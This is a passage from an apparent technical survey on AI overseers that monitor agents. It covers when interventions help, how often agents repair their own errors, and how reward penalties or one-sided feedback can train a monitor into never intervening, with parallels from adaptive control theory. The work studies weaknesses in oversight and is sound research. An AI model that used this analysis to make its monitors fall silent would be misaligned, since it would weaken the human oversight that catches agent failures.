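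Rescaling the critic's estimates lowers the intervention rate without changing how the critic ranks risks. It cut interventions on the GLM agent by 71%, from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. Yet the agent's success rate on HotPotQA did not rise: it went from 70.3% to 68.7% with rollbacks and from 67.3% to 66.7% with warnings. The interventions had done GLM little harm, so there was little to gain from removing them. The incentive to suppress interventions is only as strong as the harm they do, so optimising an overseer for this agent's success would put little pressure on it to intervene less.

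None of these monitors learned from the success rate. The researchers chose the rules and thresholds by hand, so the tables show the scores an optimiser would receive, but not whether training would reach the null policy.

### Errors that agents repair themselves

An overseer can also do harm by responding to a real error that the agent was about to correct anyway. The intervention gains nothing and may interrupt the correction.

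In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents correct themselves. They define self-recovery as the agent resolving an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without outside help. By this definition, an agent can recover from an error and still fail the task. For each error, annotators wrote down what observable evidence would show that it was resolved, then looked for the first step that met this criterion. Two language models labelled the runs independently, and three researchers checked every label. In one example, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

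The data cover 1,259 runs and 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725, or 52%. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks, the share was 54.8%, with large differences between models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its errors.
- Kimi K2.5 repaired 60.9%.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%.

On a separate set of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 repaired only 32.8% of errors. Since no other agent attempted those tasks, the low figure could be due to the model, the software around it or the tasks. The median repair took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48. In 172 cases the agent recovered without showing that it had noticed the error.

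If an overseer intervened at every error on OSWorld, most of its interventions would therefore be on errors the agent was going to fix, and it would usually have only a couple of steps in which to help. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends guidance to coding agents at Meta. The system works in the background, and some agents had already recovered by the time the guidance arrived.

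Agents that recover on their own can also make an overseer look more useful than it is. Nanda and colleagues found that agents recovered in 91% of the runs with a single intervention, but that figure has no comparison group of agents left alone. Ji and colleagues made that comparison at 200 points where their overseer, Sentry, had decided to offer guidance. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with the guidance and in 33.5% without it. The guidance therefore raised the recovery rate by 27 percentage points, and more than half of the recoveries that followed it would probably have happened anyway.

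Letting an agent repair its own errors might also help it later in the same task. Duan and colleagues found that after a successful repair, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first repair, or some types of error may be easier for them to repair. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, compared with 18.0% of those in which they repaired some and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. The repairs may not explain this difference, because easier tasks probably also have errors that are easier to repair.

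An overseer can use these findings only if it can tell which errors will last. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that reads the task and up to five steps ending at the error. For the three OSWorld models, its Macro-F1 was between 73.0 and 74.2 out of 100, a score that gives equal weight to errors the agent recovers from and errors that last. About 70% of the errors it flagged as lasting did last, and it caught between 59% and 75% of the lasting ones. The researchers told the predictor where the error was, an advantage a live overseer lacks. They also ran no interventions, so the study shows how often waiting works but not how much better or worse an intervention would have done.

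### The case for leaving the agent alone

A version of the break-even formula applies to a single error. Let s be the chance that the agent repairs the error if left alone, g the chance that an intervention fixes an error that would otherwise last, and h the chance that it spoils a repair that would otherwise succeed. Intervening improves the odds of a repair when

(1 − s) · g > s · h

The difference between the two sides is the intervention value for that error, counting only whether the error gets repaired. "Measuring what one intervention changes" explains how to estimate such values from paired runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld, s averages 65.9%, so an overseer that intervened at every error would need g to be nearly twice h to break even, even if it never raised a false alarm. A real overseer also interrupts steps that contain no error, where intervening cannot help and may do harm.

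Restraint is most clearly justified when the agent is capable and repairs its errors quickly, while the overseer can offer only a rollback or a general warning and cannot tell which errors will last. Waiting a few steps then does little harm and will often show whether the error lasts. More agents may fit this description as they improve. Within the Claude family, the newer model's repair rate was 20 points higher than the older one's.

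The conditions are demanding, however, and changing one of them can reverse the conclusion. Only 28% of the errors that the predictor flagged for Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on to recover. With s at 28%, an intervention is worthwhile if g exceeds about 0.4 times h. A predictor that is right only 70% of the time can therefore be good enough if the intervention is reasonably gentle.

Sentry, an overseer that checks whether the agent needs guidance before offering any, shows how much this check matters. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent earned an average reward of 0.170 out of 1 alone and 0.468 with Sentry. When Sentry ran without the check, the agent earned 0.136, less than it did alone. In the 200 paired comparisons, guidance led to a better final score in 74 cases, a worse one in 25 and the same one in 101. This agent was weak, so it had much to gain from help and little to lose.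 Xiao and colleagues found a smaller gain for a stronger agent. Its success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3% when an overseer chose when to refresh its observations, though the researchers had planted faulty observations in three quarters of the runs.

Interventions have helped in ordinary use as well. Nanda and colleagues switched their system on for half of Meta's coding-agent traffic for 15 days. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07% of the total, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session. These effects are far smaller than the 91% recovery rate might suggest, and neither measure shows whether the finished code was better. They are still evidence against restraint as a general rule.

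Self-recovery also depends on whether the mistake can still be undone. An agent that types into the wrong field can delete the text two steps later, but one that has paid for the wrong flight may be unable to reverse the purchase by then.

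## How the reward can make inaction the best policy

An overseer that does more harm than good should intervene less, and training will teach it to. But training can also stop an overseer from making worthwhile interventions if the reward penalises failure too little or intervention too much. One can calculate when this happens, because an overseer that maximises its reward intervenes only when doing so earns more, on average, than letting the agent continue.

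### The threshold for intervening

Suppose the overseer has one chance to intervene in a task. Five quantities matter:

- q is the probability that the agent fails if left alone.
- r is the chance that an intervention rescues a run that would have failed.
- d is the chance that it spoils a run that would have succeeded.
- c is the cost charged for intervening.
- L is the penalty for a failed task.

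Here r and d describe a single intervention, whereas in the two-by-two table they described the overseer's presence over a whole task.

As in the formula for the change in success, intervening raises the chance of success by qr − (1 − q)d on average. Each failure avoided saves L, so intervening is worth its cost when

L · [qr − (1 − q)d] > c

Dividing by L and collecting the terms in q gives the threshold:

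q > (d + c/L) / (r + d)

With no charge for intervening, this threshold is the break-even failure rate applied to a single decision, and a charge raises it. Only the ratio of c to L matters, so cutting the penalty tenfold has the same effect as raising the charge tenfold. Once c/L reaches r, the threshold is 1 and the overseer never intervenes, even when it is certain that the agent will fail. Intervening on a run that would otherwise fail saves rL on average, which is then no more than the charge c.

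| Situation | r | d | c | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's true prices | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 | 100 | 0.31 |
| Failure underpriced | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Intervention overcharged | 0.25 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Failure severely underpriced | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 1 (never intervenes) |
| Weak intervention, true prices | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 100 | 0.73 |

Suppose the calendar agent, which fails 300 of 1,000 tasks alone, has a better monitor. This monitor accurately estimates the risk of failure at 50% in 400 tasks and about 17% in the other 600. At the true prices, it should intervene in the 400 riskier tasks. Intervening rescues 50 tasks and spoils 20, which raises the success rate from 70% to 73%. The 30 extra successes are worth 3,000 and the interventions cost 400, so the net benefit is 2,600.

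Now suppose that training subtracts 10 from the reward for each failure. The same interventions add 300 to the reward and still subtract 400, so the monitor gains 100 by giving them up. None of its estimates reaches 0.57, so it earns the most reward by never intervening. Training has worked correctly, in that the monitor has found the best policy for its reward, but 30 tasks that the designer wanted to save now fail. An evaluator who looked only at the reward would see an improvement, even though the success rate had fallen by 3 points.

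Better prediction could restore some interventions without changing the penalties. If the monitor could divide the 400 riskier tasks into 200 that fail 90% of the time and 200 that fail 10% of the time, it would intervene in the first group even with a penalty of 10 per failure. It would rescue 45 tasks and spoil 2, for a net reward gain of 230.

### What puts the threshold out of reach

The most direct cause is a reward that omits a harm. If the reward counts completed bookings but ignores unapproved deposits, L is zero for an unapproved deposit. The overseer gains nothing by blocking one, so any penalty for blocking lowers its reward. Even without a penalty, the overseer sometimes blocks a legitimate payment and loses a booking, so it does best by blocking nothing. The designer can fix this by adding the harm to the reward, weighted by how much they would give up to avoid it.

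A penalty for each intervention is reasonable when it reflects the resources the intervention uses, such as time and computation for a rollback or a person's attention for a warning. It is a mistake for designers to raise the penalty to discourage disruptions that the reward already counts as failed tasks. The overseer is then penalized twice for the same harm and will give up interventions that help on balance.

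Unlike a penalty on each intervention, a cap on the intervention rate cannot make inaction the best policy for an overseer that has worthwhile interventions to make, as long as the cap is above zero. In the calendar example, each intervention in the riskier tasks is worth 7.5 on average at the true values, before subtracting anything for the intervention itself. A penalty above 7.5 would eliminate all 400 of them, whereas a cap of 5% would leave 50. A cap can still prevent most worthwhile interventions, and it does not improve the remaining ones.

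Failures can also be so rare that a flag never justifies intervening. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of failing runs and 10% of sound ones. If the agent fails 30% of its tasks, a flagged run has a 77% chance of failing. If the agent fails 2% of its tasks, that chance falls to 14%, because most flags now come from sound runs. Under the true values in the table, the monitor should intervene in the first case but not in the second.

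That conclusion depends on treating a spoiled run as just as bad as the failure the overseer is there to prevent. Often it isn't. A mistaken block might delay a booking by an hour, while a missed failure might pay the wrong person. If a disruption costs M instead of L, the threshold becomes

q > (dM + c) / (rL + dM)

With L = 100 and M = 10, this is 0.08, so a 14% risk is now well worth acting on. An overseer meant to prevent rare and serious harm therefore needs separate penalties for the two kinds of error. The section "Testing an overseer that almost never acts" covers how to evaluate one.

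Weak interventions raise the level of risk at which the overseer should act, even when the reward weights every outcome and intervention correctly. If a rollback rescues only 5% of failing runs and spoils 10% of sound ones, the overseer should wait until the risk of failure reaches 73%. Below that point it is right not to intervene. Changing the reward to make it more active would only do harm, so the engineers need a better intervention.

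### Charging for force and for wrong interruptions

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a regulator with an explicit charge for intervening. The regulator oversees 240 simulated agents on a network, each of which chooses between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour. Radical behaviour pays best unless the agent is punished for it. The regulator sees an alarm signal that is six steps old and chooses a force between 0 and 2.5, which scales the chance of punishment. At each step its reward is

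−(share of agents behaving radically) − 0.1 × force

Raising the force by 0.5 therefore subtracts 0.05 from the reward, so it produces a net gain only if it lowers the radical share by more than 5 percentage points. The reward also omits part of the harm, because it doesn't specifically penalize peaks. Itkin classed a run as "runaway" if the radical share ever rose above 40% in its second half, but the regulator gets the same reward for one step at 45% and one at 5% as for two steps at 25%.

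Over 50 simulated runs, 32% ran away with a fixed regulator and 20% with the trained one, while the share that oscillated without running away rose from 32% to 40%. The confidence interval for the fall in runaways includes zero, and Itkin treats the result as exploratory. These outcomes also don't measure how much force the regulator used. The reward in this experiment could teach an overseer to hold back, but the results are not evidence that it did so here.

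*Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026) provides better evidence about penalties. Its overseer, also called Pulse, remembers a user's preferences and watches another agent carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. At each step, Pulse can stay silent, add a relevant fact to what the agent reads next, or interrupt, which blocks an action before it runs and makes the agent plan again. An interruption is useful if, for example, the agent is about to book a hotel without checking that it offers the wake-up calls the user needs. But Pulse would be wrong to block the agent from writing a note in Obsidian when the user has asked for that, even if the user usually keeps notes in another app, Notion.

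Zhuang and colleagues trained Pulse by reinforcement learning on situations that a language model had labelled with the right response. A correct response earned +1, a wrong interruption −1 and any other error 0. They also trained a version in which a wrong interruption earned 0.

The effect of the penalty on the threshold follows from these rewards. Consider a situation where the right response is either to interrupt, with probability p, or to stay silent. If a wrong interruption earns −k, interrupting earns p − k(1 − p) on average and silence earns 1 − p. Interrupting is better when

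p > (1 + k) / (2 + k)

With no penalty, Pulse should interrupt when it estimates a more than 50% chance that the interruption is correct, and a penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 67%. The table shows the experiment's results, with the numbers of correct and wrong interruptions calculated from the published percentages. π-Bench and MCP-Persona are benchmarks of long office and personal tasks, scored by the share of checkpoints completed.

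| Version of Pulse | Interruptions | Correct | Wrong | π-Bench | MCP-Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 494 | 371 (75.1%) | 123 | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| Trained, no penalty | 557 | 381 (68.4%) | 176 | 69.2% | 43.8% |
| Trained, penalty of 1 | 346 | 281 (81.2%) | 65 | 71.9% | 46.4% |

Without the penalty, training made Pulse interrupt more often and less accurately. With the penalty, Pulse made 111 fewer wrong interruptions than the unpenalised version, but also 100 fewer correct ones. Task scores still rose. Some of the missing correct interruptions may have become unnecessary because Pulse had supplied the fact earlier, or they may have concerned minor preferences. The difference in score between the two trained versions is also small, at about 18 of 675 checkpoints on π-Bench, and some of it could be due to chance.

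In this case, the overseer intervened less and scored better without degenerate suppression. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a version that supplies facts at the start of the task and then does nothing, which is close to the null policy. It scored 56.4% on π-Bench and 33.1% on MCP-Persona, well below Pulse even before training. The reference overseer was already helping, so falling silent would have lowered the score. Another version kept the trained overseer but turned each of its blocks into advice, and it scored 61.8% and 36.3%. Being able to block therefore added about 10 points on each benchmark.

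The penalty worked well here partly because the reward also included +1 for each correct interruption. Pulse forgoes that +1 when it misses a conflict, but the loss is the same whether the agent was about to use the wrong font or pay for the wrong hotel. If conflicts were much rarer in the training data, or harder to recognise, few situations would reach the 67% threshold, and the same penalty could make the overseer stop interrupting.

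### A regulator that did not back off

A reward can also favor intervening. If it includes no penalty for disruptions or for intervening, d and c are effectively zero, so the threshold is zero and the overseer should intervene whenever there is any risk.

Itkin (2026), in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, describes a reward with nearly this fault. In this simulation, a regulator moderates content from 240 users, relying on a classifier that sometimes labels harmless or useful posts as dangerous. The regulator can punish flagged users more heavily if they are "bridges", the users who connect separate communities. A bandit, a simple learner that tries several options and favours those with the best recent rewards, sets the extra weight. It chooses among six multipliers from 1.0, which treats bridges like everyone else, to 2.0. Its reward is

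−(share of bridges wrongly flagged) − 2 × (share of bridges that are dangerous and behaving radically)

Itkin included the first term so that the bandit would reduce penalties when the classifier raised many false alarms. But the classifier alone determines how many bridges it wrongly flags, and the multiplier changes only how heavily the regulator punishes them. The first term is therefore the same for every option and cannot influence the choice, so the bandit cannot increase its reward by reducing the harm from false alarms.

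The bandit's average multiplier settled near 1.5 whether the classifier was perfect or raised many false alarms, and running the simulation four times as long did not change this. Itkin attributes the result to the reward, which reflects only the drop in dangerous behaviour under heavier punishment. That explains why the bandit didn't lower the multiplier when there were many false alarms, but by the same reasoning the multiplier should have been closer to 2.0. The six options average exactly 1.5, so choosing among them at random would give the same figure. The rewards may have been too similar for the bandit to learn a preference.

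The failure to back off also did little measurable damage. A separate measure of harm combines missed threats, wrongful suppression and the cost of enforcement. With many false alarms, it was 0.091 for the bandit, 0.087 for a fixed multiplier of 1.0 and 0.090 for a fixed multiplier of 1.8. The difference between the two fixed multipliers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

Itkin proposes multiplying the false-alarm term by the share of users punished and adding a penalty for the intensity of enforcement. In this simulation, the first change might achieve little, because the share of users punished hardly varied with the multiplier. The penalty would encourage the bandit to enforce less intensely, but it would have to be set carefully, since too high a penalty would bring back the incentive to do nothing.

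### Measuring reward against no intervention

Another remedy is to reward the overseer for the difference it makes. The designers run the task from the same point with and without the intervention, and the reward is the first result minus the second. A policy of never intervening then earns exactly zero.

This subtraction doesn't correct a badly set penalty or change which action is best. If b is the average result of leaving the agent alone, subtracting b from the rewards for intervening and staying silent leaves the gap between them the same. In the calendar example, where the penalty for a failure is set too low, at 10, intervening in a task with a 50% risk earns 10 × (0.125 − 0.05) − 1 = −0.25 relative to staying silent, so the monitor still does best by never intervening.

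The subtraction makes the result easier to interpret, because an overseer that starts out doing harm no longer gains reward by ceasing to intervene. It also removes differences in difficulty between tasks, so the overseer gets less credit for intervening in tasks that would have succeeded anyway. That makes good interventions easier to find, which may matter a great deal if most early interventions do harm.

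*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to train a listener to interrupt another agent mid-message. The method, HandRaiser, simulates the rest of the conversation from each point where the listener could interrupt. It labels an interruption as good if the agents then use fewer words overall and do at least as well on the task as they would have without it. The listener learns from these labels by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

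Here, interrupting saves tokens (pieces of words), so c is negative and the threshold falls. The likely error is interrupting too much, and untrained listeners do this. In a word-guessing game, a listener built on Llama-8B succeeded 74.3% of the time when it could not interrupt, and the agents generated 346 tokens per game. When told that it could interrupt, it succeeded 50.0% of the time, and the total rose to 461 tokens because bad interruptions led to more rounds. After training, it again succeeded 74.3% of the time, and the total fell to 262. Simply asking the speaker to be concise achieved much of that saving, cutting the total to 277 with no loss of success.

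A second system goes further and removes the reward's influence over how often the overseer intervenes. Shen, Gong and colleagues (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) trained an overseer to send short notes to an agent that answers questions by searching. At each selected point in training, the overseer writes four different notes. The agent continues twice from each note and twice without a note, and the average of the two runs without a note is the baseline.

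From these results, one part of the overseer learns to write better notes. The other learns to rank moments by how much a note changes the outcome, so a moment when notes do harm can rank as high as one when they help. Engineers then choose a threshold on this ranking, which sets how often the overseer intervenes. The reward cannot push the overseer into silence, because neither part is rewarded for withholding a note.

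Training can also strengthen a note that leads to a worse result than the baseline, because it compares each note's result with the average of the four notes and the baseline together. Suppose the agent would score 0.6 alone, and the four notes lead to scores of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average of all five is 0.28, so training strengthens the first note even though the agent would have done better without it. This may help an overseer that starts out badly to keep improving, but it means a rewarded note isn't necessarily useful.

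The notes helped overall in the tests. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the agent alone scored 42.7 out of 100 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The trained overseer raised this score by 6.7 points when the threshold allowed about one note per task, and by 17.1 points at the highest frequency tested, so a cap of one note per task would have lost more than 10 points. However, the overseer was built on a stronger model than the agent, and its notes could name the exact search to run, so some of this gain may come from the stronger model doing part of the work.

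A cap on interventions limits the damage from an overseer that does harm. Shen and colleagues also tested oversight of a team of five agents, where the overseer could pass, add a note or send work back for revision. An untrained overseer lowered the score by 1.0 point when it intervened on a quarter of the agents' turns, and by 7.1 points when it reviewed every handover. After training, the overseer that reviewed every handover raised the score by 5.3 points. Training therefore improved the result by about 12.5 points, of which 7.1 came from removing harm and 5.3 from actually helping the team.

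The trained overseer intervened on a larger share of turns, 50% compared with 42%. It made fewer interventions per task, 6.0 compared with 10.2, because the team finished its tasks in 11.9 turns instead of 24.1. The lower count is therefore not evidence that the overseer had learned restraint.

When the single agent is trained, the overseer has to write notes at every selected point, so it keeps learning what effect notes have, even where earlier ones did harm. An overseer that chooses when to intervene is not guaranteed to keep learning this. The section "Why an overseer that stops intervening may never resume" covers this problem.

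## Why an overseer that stops intervening may never resume

Even with a correctly set reward, an overseer can stop making worthwhile interventions. It learns what an intervention is worth by making it and seeing what follows. Once it stops, it still sees how often the agent fails without intervention, but it gets no new evidence about r, the chance of rescuing a failing run, or d, the chance of spoiling a sound one. If bad luck has left its estimate of r too low, the estimate will stay too low unless the overseer intervenes again.

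### Quitting after bad luck

Suppose an intervention gains 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise. Its average value is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the overseer should keep making it. But the overseer has no access to these odds. It keeps a running total of its results, starting from zero, and stops for good once the total falls below zero. This rule seems sensible because the total is negative only when interventions have done harm on average so far.

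Let h be the chance that the total ever falls to one below its starting point. The first intervention loses with probability 0.4, and the overseer quits at once. With probability 0.6 it gains, and the total stands at 1. To quit from there, the overseer has to lose ground twice, from 1 to 0 and then from 0 to −1. The odds are the same wherever the total stands, so each of these falls has probability h and both together have probability h². Therefore

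h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. The second is correct because the chance of quitting within any fixed number of interventions never exceeds 2/3. That chance is 0 before the first intervention, and if it is at most 2/3 for some number of interventions, then for one more it is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)² = 2/3.

Of 300 such overseers, about 200 would permanently stop using an intervention that helps. Most of them would stop early, 120 after their first intervention and another 29 after their third. Those that stopped after one intervention would estimate its value at −1, and nothing would ever correct that estimate.

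This mistake happens only when the intervention is useful. If the intervention instead lost 60% of the time, every overseer would eventually quit, and would be right to. An overseer that waits longer before quitting is less likely to abandon a useful intervention, but it also continues a harmful one for longer. The table shows results for overseers that quit at different totals.

| Total at which the overseer quits | Chance of giving up the useful intervention | Average number of harmful interventions before quitting |
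|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 5 |
| −3 | 30% | 15 |
| −5 | 13% | 25 |
| −10 | 2% | 50 |

Few real overseers follow such a blunt rule. An overseer built on a neural network also generalises, so a successful intervention in one situation can lead it to resume intervening in another where it had stopped. This can happen only while the overseer still intervenes in some situations.

### The hot stove effect and apple tasting

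Researchers who study organisations call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and change. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, proposed that this can happen simply because learners repeat what has worked, even without the cautious temperaments or cultures usually used to explain it.

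An overseer can keep a wrong estimate for a long time even if it only intervenes less often and never stops completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners that choose an option less often when it looks worse. An estimate that is too high leads to more trials, which correct it, while one that is too low leads to fewer. If an overseer needs 20 more interventions to correct a low estimate, it will take 20 decision points when it always intervenes and about 400 when it intervenes at 5% of them.

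Computer scientists study a similar problem called "apple tasting", because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite it. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) defines a version in which a learner accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan never learns that the applicant would have repaid it.

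The bank's case shows that one-sided feedback can also favour intervention. Suppose an overseer approves or blocks payments and later learns which of the approved ones were fraudulent. It finds out about the frauds it missed but not about the honest payments it blocked, so it may go on blocking too much. An overseer that sends warnings or orders rollbacks and learns from the results may instead go on intervening too little, because it can discover that an intervention was a mistake but not that it failed to intervene when it should have.

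One-sided feedback makes learning harder without making it impossible. *Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that the Littlestone dimension, a measure of how complex the set of candidate rules is, still determines how well a learner can do, even when no candidate rule fits the data perfectly. Nearly all the earlier methods accept some items at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* describes the first widely applicable method that doesn't, for the case where one of the candidate rules is always right. Over T decisions, its number of mistakes grows no faster than

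√(L · T · log T)

where L is the Littlestone dimension. Four times as many decisions lead to somewhat more than twice as many mistakes, so the share of decisions that are mistakes still falls towards zero.

An overseer has a harder task than an apple taster, who finds out whether an apple is good by biting it. If a run succeeds after a rollback, the overseer still doesn't know whether it would have succeeded without it. To learn whether rollbacks help, the overseer has to compare many runs with and without rollbacks, or restart the same run both ways (see "Measuring what one intervention changes").

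### A controller that turns itself off

Control engineers met a version of this trap around 1970. Suppose y is how far a process has strayed from its target, u is the correction that a controller applies, and b is the effect of one unit of correction:

next y = y + b·u + noise

The controller doesn't know b. It has an estimate, b̂, and a variance, P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, works through the controller that minimises the expected square of the next y, which is

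(y + b̂u)² + Pu² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The middle term is the cost of acting without knowing b exactly, and it grows with the size of the correction. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2b̂(y + b̂u) + 2Pu = 0, and so

u = −b̂·y / (b̂² + P)

Engineers call this cautious control. Its gain, the size of the correction for each unit of y, is b̂ / (b̂² + P). With b̂ = 1 and P = 0.25, the gain is 1/1.25 = 0.80. With b̂ = 0.2 and P = 1, the gain is 0.2/1.04, or about 0.19. A controller that treated the estimate of 0.2 as exact would use a gain of 1/0.2 = 5, so the low gain comes almost entirely from uncertainty.

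A weak correction also teaches the controller little, because the noise hides its effect. After each step, the uncertainty becomes

new P = σ²P / (σ² + u²P)

When y = 1 and σ² = 1, a gain of 0.19 reduces P only from 1 to 0.96, whereas a correction of 0.8 would have reduced it to 0.61. Because the controller is uncertain, it makes weak corrections, which do little to reduce its uncertainty.

If b is constant, P can only fall, so the controller still learns, though slowly. The danger is greater when b drifts, because old evidence loses its value. Suppose the drift adds 0.05 to P at every step. After the weak correction, P rises to 1.01 and the next correction is even weaker, whereas after a correction of 0.8, P would have fallen to 0.66. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, calls this the turn-off phenomenon and concludes that cautious control suits systems whose parameters are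 constant or nearly constant, but not time-varying systems in general.

Wieslander and Wittenmark helped to start this line of work with their 1971 paper, *An Approach to Adaptive Control Using Real Time Identification*. It describes a controller that estimates the process while running it, with a criterion chosen so that the control problem can be solved exactly. That same year, Wittenmark wrote a report on the difficulty, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. Åström's 1975 survey, *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, follows his 1971 analysis with Wittenmark and derives the cautious law for a broader class of systems.

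The parallel with an overseer is close but not exact. The cautious controller holds back because its loss is quadratic, which penalises uncertainty about an action's effect even when the estimated effect is favourable. An overseer that only maximises its average success rate has no such penalty, and stops when its estimate of an intervention's value falls below zero, as in the random walk.

However, engineers can reintroduce the caution by requiring strong evidence before the overseer acts. Suppose it may intervene only when its estimate of an intervention's value is at least two standard errors above zero. It would then need about 96 results to justify the intervention worth +0.2, even if those results matched the true odds exactly. An overseer that starts with no results would never make the first intervention.

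The controller can also recover in a way that an overseer may not. While its corrections are weak, y can drift far from the target. Since each correction is proportional to y, the corrections eventually become large enough to be informative again, though by then the process has been off target for some time. Similarly, the agent's failure rate may rise past the threshold for intervening, but the overseer calculates that threshold from its old estimates of r and d. If its estimate of r has fallen below c/L, the charge for intervening divided by the penalty for failure, no failure rate is high enough to make it intervene.

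### Acting in order to learn

The classical remedy is dual control, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed in 1960. A dual controller chooses each action partly for its immediate effect and partly for what it will reveal. The cautious controller looks only one step ahead, so it places no value on information that would help later. A dual controller optimises performance over many steps, so it can accept a worse result now to gain better control later.

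The same reasoning applies to an overseer. Suppose it has 1,000 decision points left and sees a 40% chance that its intervention is the useful kind, worth +0.2, and a 60% chance that it is the harmful kind, worth −0.2. On average, intervening is worth

0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.04

An overseer that considers only the next decision will therefore never intervene. Suppose it intervenes 100 times and continues only if more than half of those interventions succeed. This trial loses 4 on average and identifies the intervention's kind correctly at least about 97% of the time. Using the result over the other 900 decision points gains about 68 on average, for a net gain of about 64. With only 100 decision points left, the trial would use all of them, losing 4 on average with no later gain.

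Dual control has two drawbacks, and the more obvious is that the controller performs worse while it learns. In the example with b̂ = 0.2 and P = 1, the cautious correction gives an expected squared output of 1.96. The correction of 0.8, which reduces the uncertainty much faster, raises that to 2.35. This loss is immediate, while the benefit comes later and only if the controller has enough time to use what it learns.

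Choosing the best action also takes a lot of computation, because the controller has to work out how each possible action would change both the process and its own uncertainty, and then do the same for every later step. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, solved the simple system above numerically. Åström's lecture describes rescaling the problem to two variables and then calculating on a grid of 128 by 128 points, or 16,384. A third variable at the same resolution would raise that to about 2.1 million, and a fourth to about 268 million. In his 1975 survey, he considered even a numerical solution out of the question for any problem of reasonable size.

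Engineers therefore use approximations. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes that many of these start with the cautious controller and add some probing. Ritschel lists several ways to do so:

- set a minimum size for every correction;
- limit how large the uncertainty may become;
- add the uncertainty to the cost that the controller minimises;
- add a deliberate disturbance to the control signal.

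In the example, a minimum correction of 0.5 would reduce P from 1 to 0.80 and raise the expected squared output by about 5%. Ritschel points out that a minimum correction size does not prevent turn-off, and adds disturbance when turn-off happens. *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) tested a dual controller on a simplified model of helicopter vibration, where a controller that switches itself off would leave the vibration in place.

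### When every attempt is silent

Group-relative reinforcement learning, a common way of training language models that was also used for Caddie, can stop an overseer from learning even when the right answer is known. It compares a group of attempts at the same decision and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. If every attempt makes the same choice and earns the same reward, none is above or below average, and that decision produces no update.

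If an overseer intervenes with probability p in a given state, the chance that none of the n attempts in a group contains an intervention is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of intervening | All 8 attempts silent | All 16 attempts silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |

The less often the overseer intervenes in a given state, the fewer chances it has to learn that intervening there would have been better. Updates from other states may still change its behaviour in that state, since the same network makes the decisions in all of them, but those updates provide no evidence about that state.

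In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found many such missing updates when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Speaking was right at about 13% of the decision points, for example when someone had stated a wrong fact. The model reasoned in writing before each decision, and training compared its attempts in groups of eight. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight attempts earned the same reward, so the group produced no update. Many of those groups were probably right and needed no correction, but the unanimous mistakes went uncorrected too.

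The researchers then made the attempts more varied, doubled the group size and trained for longer. The share of groups that produced no update fell to about 3 in 16, but performance on new conversations levelled off at about the same point as before. Something besides missing updates was therefore also limiting performance, and may have mattered more.

This model did not fall silent either. After training for accuracy, it missed 39.5% of the opportunities to speak, down from 57.9%, and its rate of speaking when it should have stayed silent rose from 23.2% to 32.9%. Mendi and Bent warn that results varied more between repeated training runs than between the rewards they compared. The experiment is evidence that group-relative training can withhold updates, but not that withholding them produces a silent overseer.

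A heavier penalty for silence made the model speak more often but did not improve its judgement of when to speak. In a single run, each missed opportunity carried a penalty of 0.5, and speaking wrongly carried none. The model then missed only 15.8% of opportunities, but it spoke at 79.0% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

Training directly on the correct decisions worked better. A version that learned to answer without written reasoning missed 7.9% of opportunities and spoke at 27.6% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, although it left no reasoning to inspect. This training was possible because the dataset contains the right answer for every decision point, whatever the model chooses. An overseer that learns from task results has no such answers, because no one knows what an intervention would achieve until someone tries it.

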